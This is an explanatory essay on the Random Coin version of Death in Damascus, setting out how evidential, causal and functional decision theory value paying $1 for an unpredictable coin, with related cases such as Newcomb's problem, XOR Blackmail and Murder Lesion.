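# Evidential Decision Theory and the Random Coin Version of Death in Damascus

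## The Random Coin case and where it comes from

Random Coin is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In it, Death is coming for you tomorrow, and he will look for you in whichever of two cities he has predicted you will be in. He predicts your choices perfectly. For $1, though, you can let a coin choose the city, and he cannot predict how it will land. If you pay, you have an even chance of living instead of certainly dying.

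Paying looks like the obvious choice, but one of the leading theories of rational choice, as philosophers usually apply it, recommends keeping the dollar. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) use the case to argue that this theory is wrong. They adapted the case from "Dicing with Death" (2014), in which the philosopher Arif Ahmed added the coin to a 1978 puzzle called Death in Damascus.

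### Credence, utility and three theories

A decision problem has acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things you can do, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. States are the ways the world might be that you do not control, such as rain or no rain. An act and a state together fix an outcome. For example, if you take the umbrella and it rains, you stay dry. Your credence in a state is how confident you are that it is actual, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much you want it. Levinstein and Soares measure utility in dollars and suppose that your life is worth $1,000 to you, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

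To find the expected utility of an act, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A ticket that costs $1 and has a 0.3 chance of paying $1,000 has an expected utility of 299.

According to all three theories relevant here, you should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to use in calculating it. The difference arises because an act can be evidence for something without causing it. The entry *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

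Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that you perform it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed what you cannot affect. Functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, is the view that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in a predictor's forecast.

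EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and otherwise has left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is inside. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, building on a proposal by Robert Stalnaker, distinguished the two theories and argued for CDT. Their paper also contains Death in Damascus, a problem that has troubled causal decision theorists ever since.

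### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper begin with a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the story back through Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933) to versions from the ninth century and probably earlier, with other cities in place of Damascus and Aleppo.

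Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book. The entries are made weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The man knows all this. He cannot change the entry now, but his decision is strong evidence of which city it names.

Levinstein and Soares assign dollar values to the problem. You are in Damascus, and you can stay for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death made his prediction yesterday and cannot change it. He is a perfect predictor, though they note that a nearly perfect one would work just as well. If you and Death are in different cities tomorrow, you survive, which is worth $1,000.

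An act credence is your own probability, while you are still deliberating, that you will perform a given act. Suppose you start out 90 percent sure that you will stay in Damascus. Since Death predicts you perfectly, you should also be 90 percent sure that he will be there. If you treat his location as already settled, staying gives you a 0.1 chance of $1,000, worth $100, while fleeing to Aleppo gives you a 0.9 chance of $1,000, minus $1 for the journey, worth $899. So you lean toward Aleppo. But as you become surer that you will go there, you also become surer that Death is waiting there. By the time you are 90 percent sure of fleeing, staying is worth $900 and fleeing only $99, so you want to stay. The two options are worth the same only when your credence in staying is 0.5005, which is slightly more than half because fleeing costs $1.

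*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) quotes Gibbard and Harper's description of the man's trouble: "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Yudkowsky and Soares think the trouble is avoidable. They say it arises only if you imagine changing your decision while the prediction stays the same, which they find strange to imagine when you know the predictor is accurate. A causal decision theorist will answer that the prediction does stay the same, since Death made it yesterday. Much of the later argument about the coin depends on this disagreement.

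The original problem has no penalty for travelling, so the two cities are equally good options. Later writers added one. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, values survival at 10 units and subtracts 1 for fleeing, while Yudkowsky and Soares value survival at $1,000,000 and charge $1,000 for fleeing. With a penalty in place, it sounds sensible to say that you will die wherever you go and might as well avoid the penalty. Someone who reasons in the way just described may still flee. Levinstein and Soares find it odd that a person could reason her way into paying $1 to die in Aleppo, and they introduce the coin to show what they believe has gone wrong.

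### Coins that Death can and cannot predict

Tossing a coin is a natural response to Death in Damascus, and Harper proposed something similar in 1986. Whether it helps depends on what Death knows and does. Armendt mentions a variant by Paul Weirich in which Death would know if the man used a chance device, and would interrupt other appointments to find him wherever he was. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it and then solving the new one. Random Coin adds an option, so it is best treated as a separate problem.

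Levinstein and Soares allow you to toss a mental coin in Death in Damascus, with any bias you like, but they stipulate that Death can predict the result. They call such a coin pseudo-random. You can find no pattern in how it lands beyond the share of heads and tails, but Death knows how it will land, and you know that he knows. For example, you might decide to stay if the fortieth decimal digit of the square root of 7 is odd. You probably don't know whether it is, but Death foresaw that you would choose this rule and has had plenty of time to work out the digit. A truly random coin, by contrast, is indeterministic, so nothing Death could learn beforehand settles how it will land.

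The case depends on this stipulation. If you could fool Death with a mental coin, he would not be a perfect predictor, and you would not need to buy a coin. Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, distinguishes two things Death might be able to foresee, namely how the coin on sale will land and how your indecision will end if you stay torn between the cities until something, perhaps a whim, tips you one way. If Death can foresee neither, your indecision already gives you an even chance of living, and buying the coin wastes money. If he can foresee the coin, buying it does not help you. The purchase improves your chances only if he can foresee how your indecision will end but not how the coin will land. Ahmed built his case on that combination, and Levinstein and Soares kept it.

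### From Ahmed's merchant to Random Coin

Lu retells Ahmed's case in *On Dicing with Death*. After Death has spoken to you, a merchant offers, for a small fee, to let a fair coin decide whether you go to Aleppo (heads) or Damascus (tails). You ask whether Death has already predicted your answer to this offer. The merchant says that Death has, but that he cannot predict the coin toss, which is truly indeterministic. Ahmed sets the value of your life at 10 and leaves the fee as an arbitrary small amount. Death's predictions are highly accurate, and the ride to Aleppo costs nothing.

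In Levinstein and Soares the merchant becomes a man named Rhinehart, and the terms are these:

- You die only if you and Death are in the same city tomorrow.
- Death made his prediction long ago and cannot change it.
- You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and both are free.
- For $1 you can buy a truly indeterministic coin, which lands heads with probability 0.5, and go where it sends you.
- Death can predict whether you will buy the coin, but he can do no better than chance at predicting how it lands.
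- If you do not buy the coin, he is a perfect predictor of where you end up.

They therefore changed little. They put dollar figures on the life and the fee, replaced a highly accurate Death with one who predicts perfectly unless you buy the coin, and removed the $1 charge for fleeing that they had used in their own Death in Damascus. Removing that charge makes the comparison cleaner, because the two cities now cost the same and you can spend money only on being unpredictable.

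Before the journal published the case, Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it in nearly the same words in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, at a workshop in Seattle. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a very similar case, in which someone deliberates about Death in Damascus, settles on a belief about what she will do, and only then hears that she can buy a truly random coin for $1.

The payoffs in Random Coin depend on what you do and on where Death is:

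| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 499 (expected) | 499 (expected) |

The figure of 499 is a buyer's average payoff. She ends up with −1 if she meets Death, having lost her life and her dollar, and with 999 if she misses him. Each result has a probability of one half, wherever Death is, because the coin is fair. Ahmed's own table has four columns, one for each pairing of Death's city with heads or tails, and averaging over the coin reduces them to two.

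The table does not show how likely each column is, and this is where the theories disagree. If you do not buy the coin, Death's prediction is perfect, so you know before you choose that neither of the outcomes worth 1,000 will happen. A causal decision theorist still gives those outcomes weight, because where you go has no causal effect on where Death is. On the usual versions of CDT, the coin is then not worth its price. Followers of EDT and FDT give those outcomes no weight and buy the coin, though for different reasons.

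Levinstein and Soares do not say where Death waits if he foresees that you will buy the coin. They imagine an appointment book that either lists your location or records that you will randomize, but the second kind of entry gives him no location. If you buy, this makes no difference, since your chance of survival is one half wherever he waits. It could matter if you are nearly certain that you will buy and then consider saving the dollar. If you suppose that Death stays in Damascus when he has no better information, going straight to Aleppo will look both safe and free. The missing detail therefore affects whether buying the coin is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks at least as good as every alternative when you suppose that you have decided to buy.

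### The theory under attack

Levinstein and Soares use Random Coin to argue against CDT. They accept that EDT gets the case right but object that it does so for the wrong reason, because an evidential decision theorist counts every correlation between her act and the world, including correlations that Levinstein and Soares consider spurious. To argue against EDT, they use a separate problem about a blackmail letter.

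Levinstein and Soares prefer cases like this one to Newcomb's problem because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are badly split, and a verdict that half the audience rejects is weak evidence for any theory. They expect much wider agreement about Random Coin, and find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would turn down the coin in practice. But Lu defends CDT and argues that the intuition in favor of the coin is mistaken. In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares limit their objection to the versions of CDT developed by James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, and leave open that some other version might recommend buying the coin.

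## Why evidential and functional decision theory buy the coin

### The evidential calculation

To evaluate an act under EDT, you suppose that you perform it and ask how likely each state then is. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the states *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is your credence in *s* on the supposition that you perform *a*, and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome of performing *a* in *s*.

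Random Coin has two states, Death in Damascus and Death in Aleppo. If you do not buy the coin, Death is certain to be where you are, so the results are:

- Stay in Damascus: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1,000 = 0
- Go to Aleppo: 0 × 1,000 + 1 × 0 = 0
- Buy the coin: 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

You can work out the last line without knowing where Death waits for a buyer. Suppose he is in Damascus with probability *q*. The coin sends you to Aleppo half the time, where you live with probability *q*, and to Damascus the other half, where you live with probability 1 − *q*. Your chance of living is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 whatever *q* is. This requires a fair coin. If the coin sent you to Aleppo 60 percent of the time, Death could wait there and cut your chance to 0.4.

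EDT can also recommend buying the coin when the predictor is imperfect. Let *p* be the probability that Death is in the city you choose if you choose without the coin, and let *c* be the price of the coin. Each city is worth 1,000(1 − *p*) and the coin is worth 500 − *c*, so EDT recommends buying whenever *c* is less than 1,000(*p* − 0.5).

| Death's accuracy | Value of choosing a city | Highest price worth paying for the coin |
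|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $500 |
| 0.99 | 10 | $490 |
| 0.9 | 100 | $400 |
| 0.6 | 400 | $100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | $0 |

The coin is worth buying for $1 if Death's accuracy is above 50.1 percent. If he predicts one city better than the other, the relevant comparison is between the coin and the city he predicts less accurately. For example, if he catches 99 percent of those who stay in Damascus but only 90 percent of those who go to Aleppo, going to Aleppo is worth $100, and the coin is worth buying for at most $400.

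### Why deliberating does not change the verdict

In Death in Damascus, a follower of CDT who leans toward one city acquires a reason to prefer the other. A follower of EDT also becomes surer that Death is in Damascus as she becomes surer that she will stay there, but she evaluates staying using her credence that Death is in Damascus *given* that she stays. This is her credence that both are true divided by her credence that she stays. If she is 90 percent sure of staying, it is 0.9 divided by 0.9, and if she is 10 percent sure, it is 0.1 divided by 0.1. Both equal 1, so staying is worth 0 however sure she is of staying. The same reasoning applies to Aleppo.

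If she is certain that she will not perform an act, her credence in the act is zero and the division fails. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore leave such acts out of EDT's comparison. For example, if she were certain that she would never buy the coin, she could not evaluate buying it. They cite Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 point that a follower of EDT with suitably extreme credences about her own acts can end up doing anything.

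Yudkowsky and Soares give another case, in which a little doubt does not solve the problem. You can take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make you do the opposite of what you otherwise would, and you will then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose you believe that you almost always take the $1. Then taking the $100 is strong evidence that a cosmic ray has struck you, so EDT recommends taking the $1. This problem does not arise in Random Coin, because the set-up stipulates that the coin gives you an even chance, whatever leads you to buy it.

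### Right for the wrong reason

Levinstein and Soares object that EDT recommends the coin only because buying it is correlated with surviving, and that EDT would give a spurious correlation the same weight. In 1981, David Lewis similarly accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news."

Their example is XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true.) You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how you would respond to a certain letter. She sends it only if exactly one of these statements holds:

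- You do not have termites, and you will pay her $1,000 when you get the letter.
- You have termites, and you will not pay.

You have just received a letter explaining all this. Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that this is not blackmail in the usual sense, and that the predictor does not threaten you with anything. Your house either already has termites or it doesn't.

Once you have the letter, paying means that you have no termites and lose only $1,000, while refusing means that you have them and lose $1,000,000. So EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. It only makes you someone who gets the letter when you have no termites rather than when you do. A predictor who knows that you follow EDT can collect $1,000 from you by sending the letter when you have no termites.

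### The evidentialist's answer

An evidentialist can reply that her critics apply a double standard. They fault CDT for giving weight to outcomes that you know will not happen, such as going to Aleppo without the coin and finding that Death is elsewhere. But when they argue against paying the letter writer, they give weight to an outcome in which you get the letter, pay, and have termites anyway, which the predictor's honesty and accuracy rule out just as firmly. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* but explain its appeal in similar terms. If you want to know how well an act will turn out, it is natural to consider only the possibilities in which you perform it.

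The evidentialist can also agree that, before any letter arrives, it would be wise to commit to refusing. At that stage, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites and can only cost you money. On her view, the letter is new information, which can change what you ought to do.

This answer is consistent, but it does not remove the discomfort. The same number of houses will have termites however many homeowners adopt a policy of paying. But more people live when more people buy coins, because half of those who buy one survive and everyone who doesn't buy one dies.

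Isaacs and Levinstein, the latter also a co-author of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, sharpened the charge of news management with a case that needs no uncanny predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he finds out, he spends two rounds in a cell, with one flash of light in each. The light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1 if the coin landed heads, and the probabilities are reversed if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. His captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he would choose the same way every time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

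If John does not pay, he should be 90 percent sure that he faces torture. If he pays, the flash in front of him may be one that he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails. The exact figure depends on how he should reason when he does not know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid a dispute about this by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, and calculate that John should be about 86.7 percent sure of torture if he pays. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided he cares much more about torture than about a dollar or two. But the coin has already landed, and captors torture payers exactly as often as they torture non-payers, so paying only makes the light less informative.

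Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is stronger than XOR Blackmail because John predicts only himself and tampers directly with the signal he will read. They concede that EDT would plausibly give a different answer if restricted to ratifiable options, though they are skeptical of the restriction. Their case counts against EDT as a general theory but does not show that buying the coin is a mistake. Under both of EDT's rivals here, CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar.

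### How functional decision theory reaches 499

FDT is an attempt to justify buying the coin without also justifying payment to the letter writer. Its formula is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(procedure outputs *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works on a graph in which arrows show what depends on what. You set one variable to a chosen value, recalculate everything that depends on it and leave the rest unchanged. Levinstein and Soares summarize how FDT differs from their version of CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The variable you set is your act in their version of CDT, and the output of the procedure that selects your act in FDT.

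In Random Coin, both your act and Death's forecast are downstream of your procedure. So you consider each possible output in turn:

- If the procedure outputs "stay", you stay and Death has forecast that you would. He is in Damascus, and the value is 0.
- If it outputs "go", he is in Aleppo when you get there, and the value is again 0.
- If it outputs "buy", Death has forecast the purchase but not how the coin will land. You have an even chance of living, and the value is 499.

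EDT gives the same numbers. Both theories also imply that a free pseudo-random coin is worthless, because Death can foresee how it will land.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that yesterday's forecast can depend on today's decision without any signal travelling back in time, because your choice and an accurate forecast of it both depend on what your decision procedure outputs. They call this subjunctive dependence, and they compare you and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other still shows 7336, because both answers depend on the same arithmetic. Death doesn't have to run a copy of your mind to make his forecast. Levinstein and Soares allow him to look you up in an appointment book, as long as the entry reliably reflects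 what your procedure would output.

XOR Blackmail is different because your procedure affects whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites. Levinstein and Soares calculate the value of paying as −1,001,000*t* − 1,000(1 − *t*) and the value of refusing as −1,000,000*t*. Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever *t* is. CDT also recommends refusing, but followers of the two theories would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose an agent refuses and has termites. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of CDT would say that paying would have left her with the letter, the termites and less money, even though the predictor would then have been wrong. A follower of FDT would say that the letter would never have come if she had paid.

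### When Death's forecast rests on a trait

EDT and FDT agree about the coin only because Death's forecast depends on your procedure. Levinstein and Soares alter Newcomb's problem to show that FDT requires this kind of link. In their version, the predictor looks only at eye color, and 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this will take both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever her procedure had output.

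You can apply the same test to Random Coin, but eye color won't distinguish the theories. If you knew that Death expects blue-eyed people in Aleppo and that your eyes were blue, you would know where he was. Under both theories, you would then go to Damascus without buying the coin. The trait has to be hidden from you. Suppose that Death bases his forecasts on a gene, and you don't know whether you have it. People with the gene nearly always choose Aleppo and people without it nearly always choose Damascus, so his forecasts for people who do not buy the coin are right 99 percent of the time.

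Nothing has changed for a follower of EDT. If she chooses a city, she is 99 percent likely to meet Death there, so each city is worth 10 and the coin is worth 499. A follower of FDT treats the gene as something her decision procedure cannot affect. If her credence that Death is in Aleppo is *r*, then staying is worth 1,000*r* and going to Aleppo is worth 1,000(1 − *r*). At least one of these is 500 or more, so she does not pay for the coin.

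If the correlation also holds for followers of FDT, this result is awkward, because nearly everyone who turns down the coin will die. Levinstein and Soares make the same objection to CDT in the original case. Their best defense is to deny that the correlation would hold for followers of FDT, as they do in a similar problem called Murder Lesion, which they take from Joyce. In that problem, you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but causes them to miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten of those without it. People without the lesion always hit when they shoot. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and not shooting 0.

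Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends against it. If you hold the chance of the lesion fixed at one fifth, shooting is worth 2. Levinstein and Soares point out that FDT is a fixed function of its inputs, so a lesion can override the procedure in some people but cannot change its output. In the version of the case they work through, FDT recommends shooting, because its advice makes a difference only when nothing has overridden it. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors that the procedure does not control.

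The functional decision theorist can give the same defense in the gene case. It is plausible if the gene overrides people's decisions, but it would not help if people who decided entirely by FDT still met Death 99 percent of the time. She would then have to explain the correlation in some other way or admit that following her theory can also lead her to turn down a coin that would have saved her.

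It is also hard to say when a forecast depends on your procedure. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor who puts people into categories and relies on what earlier participants in each category did. She does not model your decision procedure, but some of those participants may have reasoned as you do. If so, imagining a different output from your procedure might mean imagining that they chose differently, which would change her records and her prediction of you. The paper calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and does not pursue it. If it is legitimate, even a forecast based on eye color could depend on your procedure, and FDT might recommend the coin after all.

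### What functional decision theory still lacks

To settle questions like this, FDT would need an account of what it means to suppose that a procedure gives a different output from its actual one. A fixed function logically must give the same output for the same input, so if your procedure in fact outputs "buy", supposing that it outputs "stay" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Philosophers call statements about such impossibilities counterlogicals or counterpossibles. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there is no full theory of them yet. There is also no full theory of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, which matters if Death's model of you is only approximate.

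Yudkowsky and Soares assume that you already have a graph showing what depends on your decision procedure. They say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz is less optimistic. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and found that it said too little about this point. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction, but they then accept anything that follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if your procedure had output "stay", Death would have been in Damascus and also in Aleppo. Schwarz also doubts that your credences would still obey the laws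 of probability under such a supposition, and he asks whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one.

He suggests a simpler supposition, that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in this problem. This is possible, since there could be agents of each kind, and it apparently works just as well in Random Coin. If you had been the kind of agent who stays, an accurate Death would have predicted that, and the values would again be 0, 0 and 499. So the recommendation to buy the coin does not seem to depend on solving FDT's hardest problem.

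Other writers have tried to supply the missing theory or do without it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same in the abstract and ignores logical counterfactuals altogether. *Operationalizing FDT* attempts the harder task of working out which logical facts depend on which. It proposes looking at patterns of independence in the beliefs of someone who is still uncertain about those facts, much as researchers infer causal graphs from data. But you may already know the facts. If you have worked out that FDT recommends buying the coin, you would have to forget this, or somehow return to an earlier state of mind, before you could consider what would follow from a different answer. The post doesn't propose a specific way to do that.

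*Operationalizing FDT* also compares FDT with a version of EDT on which you choose the policy that looked best before you received your evidence. That version buys the coin, and it refuses to pay the letter writer because a policy of paying was never evidence about termites. It therefore gives the same answers as FDT without using impossible suppositions. The author wants a decision theory to give the right answer "for the right reason", but is very uncertain whether that reason is evidential or logical.

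## Why causal decision theory refuses the coin, and whether it should

### The causal calculation

EDT and FDT both value the coin at 499 and each city at 0. CDT gives the coin the same value but puts a much higher value on the cities. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* its formula is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(Act = *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

Your act has no causal effect on where Death is, so setting it leaves your credence about his location unchanged. If *d* is your credence that he is in Damascus, the values are:

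- Stay in Damascus: 1,000(1 − *d*)
- Go to Aleppo: 1,000*d*
- Buy the coin: 499, as before

The values of the two cities add up to 1,000, so at least one city is always worth 500 or more.

| Credence that Death is in Damascus | Stay | Go to Aleppo | Buy the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 900 | 499 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 600 | 499 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 499 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 200 | 499 |

Causal decision theory would refuse the coin even at a price of one cent, because the coin would then be worth 499.99, still less than the better city is worth.

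This argument is less direct than CDT's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which doesn't require a view about what the predictor did. In Random Coin, neither city beats the coin in both of Death's possible locations, because each city is worth nothing if Death is there. Lu notes that a free half-and-half mixture of the two cities would beat the coin in both locations, because it would be worth 500 in each. But if you can only choose a city or buy the coin, the argument against buying it requires you to have a definite credence about where Death is.

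### Where deliberation comes to rest

The calculation rules out the coin, but it doesn't settle which city to choose, because your credence about Death's location depends on what you expect to do. To address this, Joyce adds a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. You start with credences strictly between 0 and 1 about which act you will choose, and use them to work out how likely Death is to be in each city. You then calculate the value of each option and become somewhat more confident, but not certain, that you will do what looks attractive. This changes your credence about Death's location, so you calculate again.

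Armendt describes a family of rules for these adjustments, which Skyrms says "seek the good". Under these rules, you raise your credence in an option exactly when it looks better than your current expectation for the whole problem. Suppose you are 70 percent sure of staying, 20 percent sure of going and 10 percent sure of buying the coin, and you think Death is equally likely to be in either city if you buy. Your credence that he is in Damascus is then 0.75. Staying is worth 250, going 750 and the coin 499, and your overall expectation is about 375. Going and buying are both worth more than that, so at first you become more confident that you will do each.

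The coin loses its appeal as you deliberate. In a deliberational equilibrium, further reflection gives you no reason to change your act credences, so every option with positive credence must be as good as the best one. The coin is worth less than 500, and one city is always worth at least that much, so your credence in buying the coin must be zero. If you were then more than half sure of staying, going would look better, and vice versa. The only equilibrium is therefore to be half sure of staying and half sure of going, which makes each city worth 500.

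Joyce thinks you should not act before your deliberation reaches equilibrium, because your own evaluations are freely available evidence about where Death is, which you should use before deciding. Once you reach equilibrium, he permits you to go to either city. Armendt thinks CDT doesn't need this requirement. On his view, CDT recommends whatever looks best given your beliefs when deliberation ends, so someone who stopped after the first step above would go to Aleppo. CDT rejects the coin on both views, because at every stage the coin is worth less than one of the cities.

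### What refusing costs

Buyers average 499 and refusers average 0, and everyone involved can work this out beforehand.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the case, a follower of CDT named Carl refuses the coin even though he believes that he will die if he chooses a city himself and that the coin would give him an even chance of living. When he evaluates a city, he holds Death's location fixed, so he acts as though he already had at least an even chance without the coin. He therefore puts no value on it and says he would rather take his chances "with certain death." They also consider a Carl who uses Joyce's model and settles the matter with a mental coin. This coin is useless because Death can foresee how it lands, but Carl values it as highly as the real one.

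A causal decision theorist can explain why Carl's beliefs are consistent. At equilibrium he is certain that Death will be in the city he ends up in, but he doesn't know which city that is, so he gives Damascus and Aleppo each an even chance of being safe. He is right that one of them is safe, and he could go there for free. Anyone who buys the coin and survives could have gone to the same city without paying. If you hold Death's location fixed, they would then have been alive and a dollar richer.

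Carl's beliefs are consistent, then, but that doesn't show he is using the right ones to decide. Levinstein and Soares reply that if the buyer had gone to that city without the coin, Death would have been there. The two sides agree about who lives and who dies but disagree, as they do about Newcomb's problem, about which supposition should guide a choice. Here, though, the causal decision theorist's supposition leads her to choose an option she knows will kill her.

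### The argument from average returns

David Lewis called the argument that a theory must be wrong if its followers predictably end up worse off "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists have had an answer since Gibbard and Harper's paper. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually do better because the predictor has usually given them a full box. But among people with the same contents in the closed box, those who take both are always $1,000 richer. Lu defends refusing the coin in a similar way, conceding that followers of CDT will do badly but arguing that Death has put them in a bad position. One could also invent a demon who punishes anyone who deliberates as CDT recommends, and this would not discredit the theory.

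The trouble with this defense is that buyers and refusers have the same options: one safe city, one deadly city and a coin for sale. Death also doesn't punish people for how they deliberate, since an evidentialist who went to Aleppo on a whim would die there too.

Spencer makes this point with a case called Frustrating Boxes in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection edited by Ahmed. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one box and left the other empty. If she predicted that you would take a box, she put the money in the other one. If she predicted that you would take the envelope, she tossed a fair coin to decide where to put it. At equilibrium, each box looks worth $50, so CDT rules out the envelope. But people who take a box almost always get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40. Those who take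 a box can't blame their opportunities, because everyone faces $100, $40 and an empty box. Spencer concludes that the usual reply to the argument from average returns is harder to make here than in Newcomb's problem.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, takes another approach and argues that evidentialists cannot afford to rely on average returns, because some games favor a version of CDT. In one such game, a chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin then guesses how it landed. Before the game, he accurately predicted what the chooser would announce after heads and after tails. The chooser's payoffs are as follows:

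| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible chooser announces "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT expects the demon to have predicted whatever she does. If she would announce "Up" after either result, he learns nothing and guesses at random, so she averages 34. If she would announce "Down" after tails, he guesses correctly and she gets 44. She therefore announces "Down". But the demon can then infer from "Up" that the coin landed heads, so she gets 40 after heads and averages 42 overall.

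Weatherson compares her with a follower of J. Dmitri Gallow's causal theory. After tails, the follower in effect adds up what she would get from each announcement under each of the demon's possible predictions. "Up" totals 74 (34 + 40) and "Down" totals 66 (22 + 44), so the follower announces "Up". Because she announces "Up" every time, the demon has to guess, and her average over the four possible results is 127.

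Ian Wells had already described a game in which followers of EDT do worse because they pay to stop themselves making a later choice. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, since followers of the two theories know different things about what they will do later. Weatherson doubts the objection but designed the new game to avoid it, by giving all choosers who see tails the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads.

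This is a good reply to an evidentialist who thinks lower average returns are enough to refute a theory, but it does not show that refusing the coin is rational. In Weatherson's game, a follower of EDT loses money because what she does after tails affects what the demon can infer after heads. Random Coin has no second situation in which refusing could benefit the agent. Weatherson also says the reply does not apply to Levinstein and Soares's own theory, which evaluates the whole procedure rather than a single choice, although he thinks that theory faces other objections.

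### Choosing now and picking later

In Ahmed's collection, Joyce defends CDT by trying to explain why buying looks so attractive. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, another review of the collection, by Gallow, presents Joyce's defense through a milder version of the case. You must drink one of two vials, one of which contains a lethal poison. An evil genius, who is right 60 percent of the time, predicted your choice and put the poison in the vial she expected you to take. You can pay a pittance to have a coin toss decide which vial you drink. She cannot predict how the coin will land, and if she foresaw that you would use it, she tossed her own coin to decide where to put the poison.

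You have a 40 percent chance of living if you choose a vial yourself and a 50 percent chance if you use the coin. The extra 10 percentage points seem well worth a small fee. But at equilibrium you think each vial is equally likely to be safe, so CDT treats choosing one yourself as no worse than using the coin and does not permit you to pay.

You then have to go from being undecided to drinking one of the vials. If you start to choose the left vial because it seems best, this is evidence that the poison is on the left, and the right vial starts to look better. Joyce's solution is to pick, which means to settle the matter by a process that does not respond to how good the options are. He calls picking "inherently arational." Because you no longer act on a comparison of the options, your new evidence about the poison doesn't make you deliberate again.

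Joyce then distinguishes two decision problems. In the first, you choose among the coin, the left vial and the right vial. In the second, you choose whether to use the coin, and if you don't, you pick a vial later. CDT recommends paying for the coin in the second problem. Your later pick is an event that your present choice can bring about, not one of your present options, and you know that such picks lead to the poison 60 percent of the time. Refusing the coin therefore causes you to face worse odds. Joyce suggests that people who feel they should pay in the first problem are confusing it with the second.

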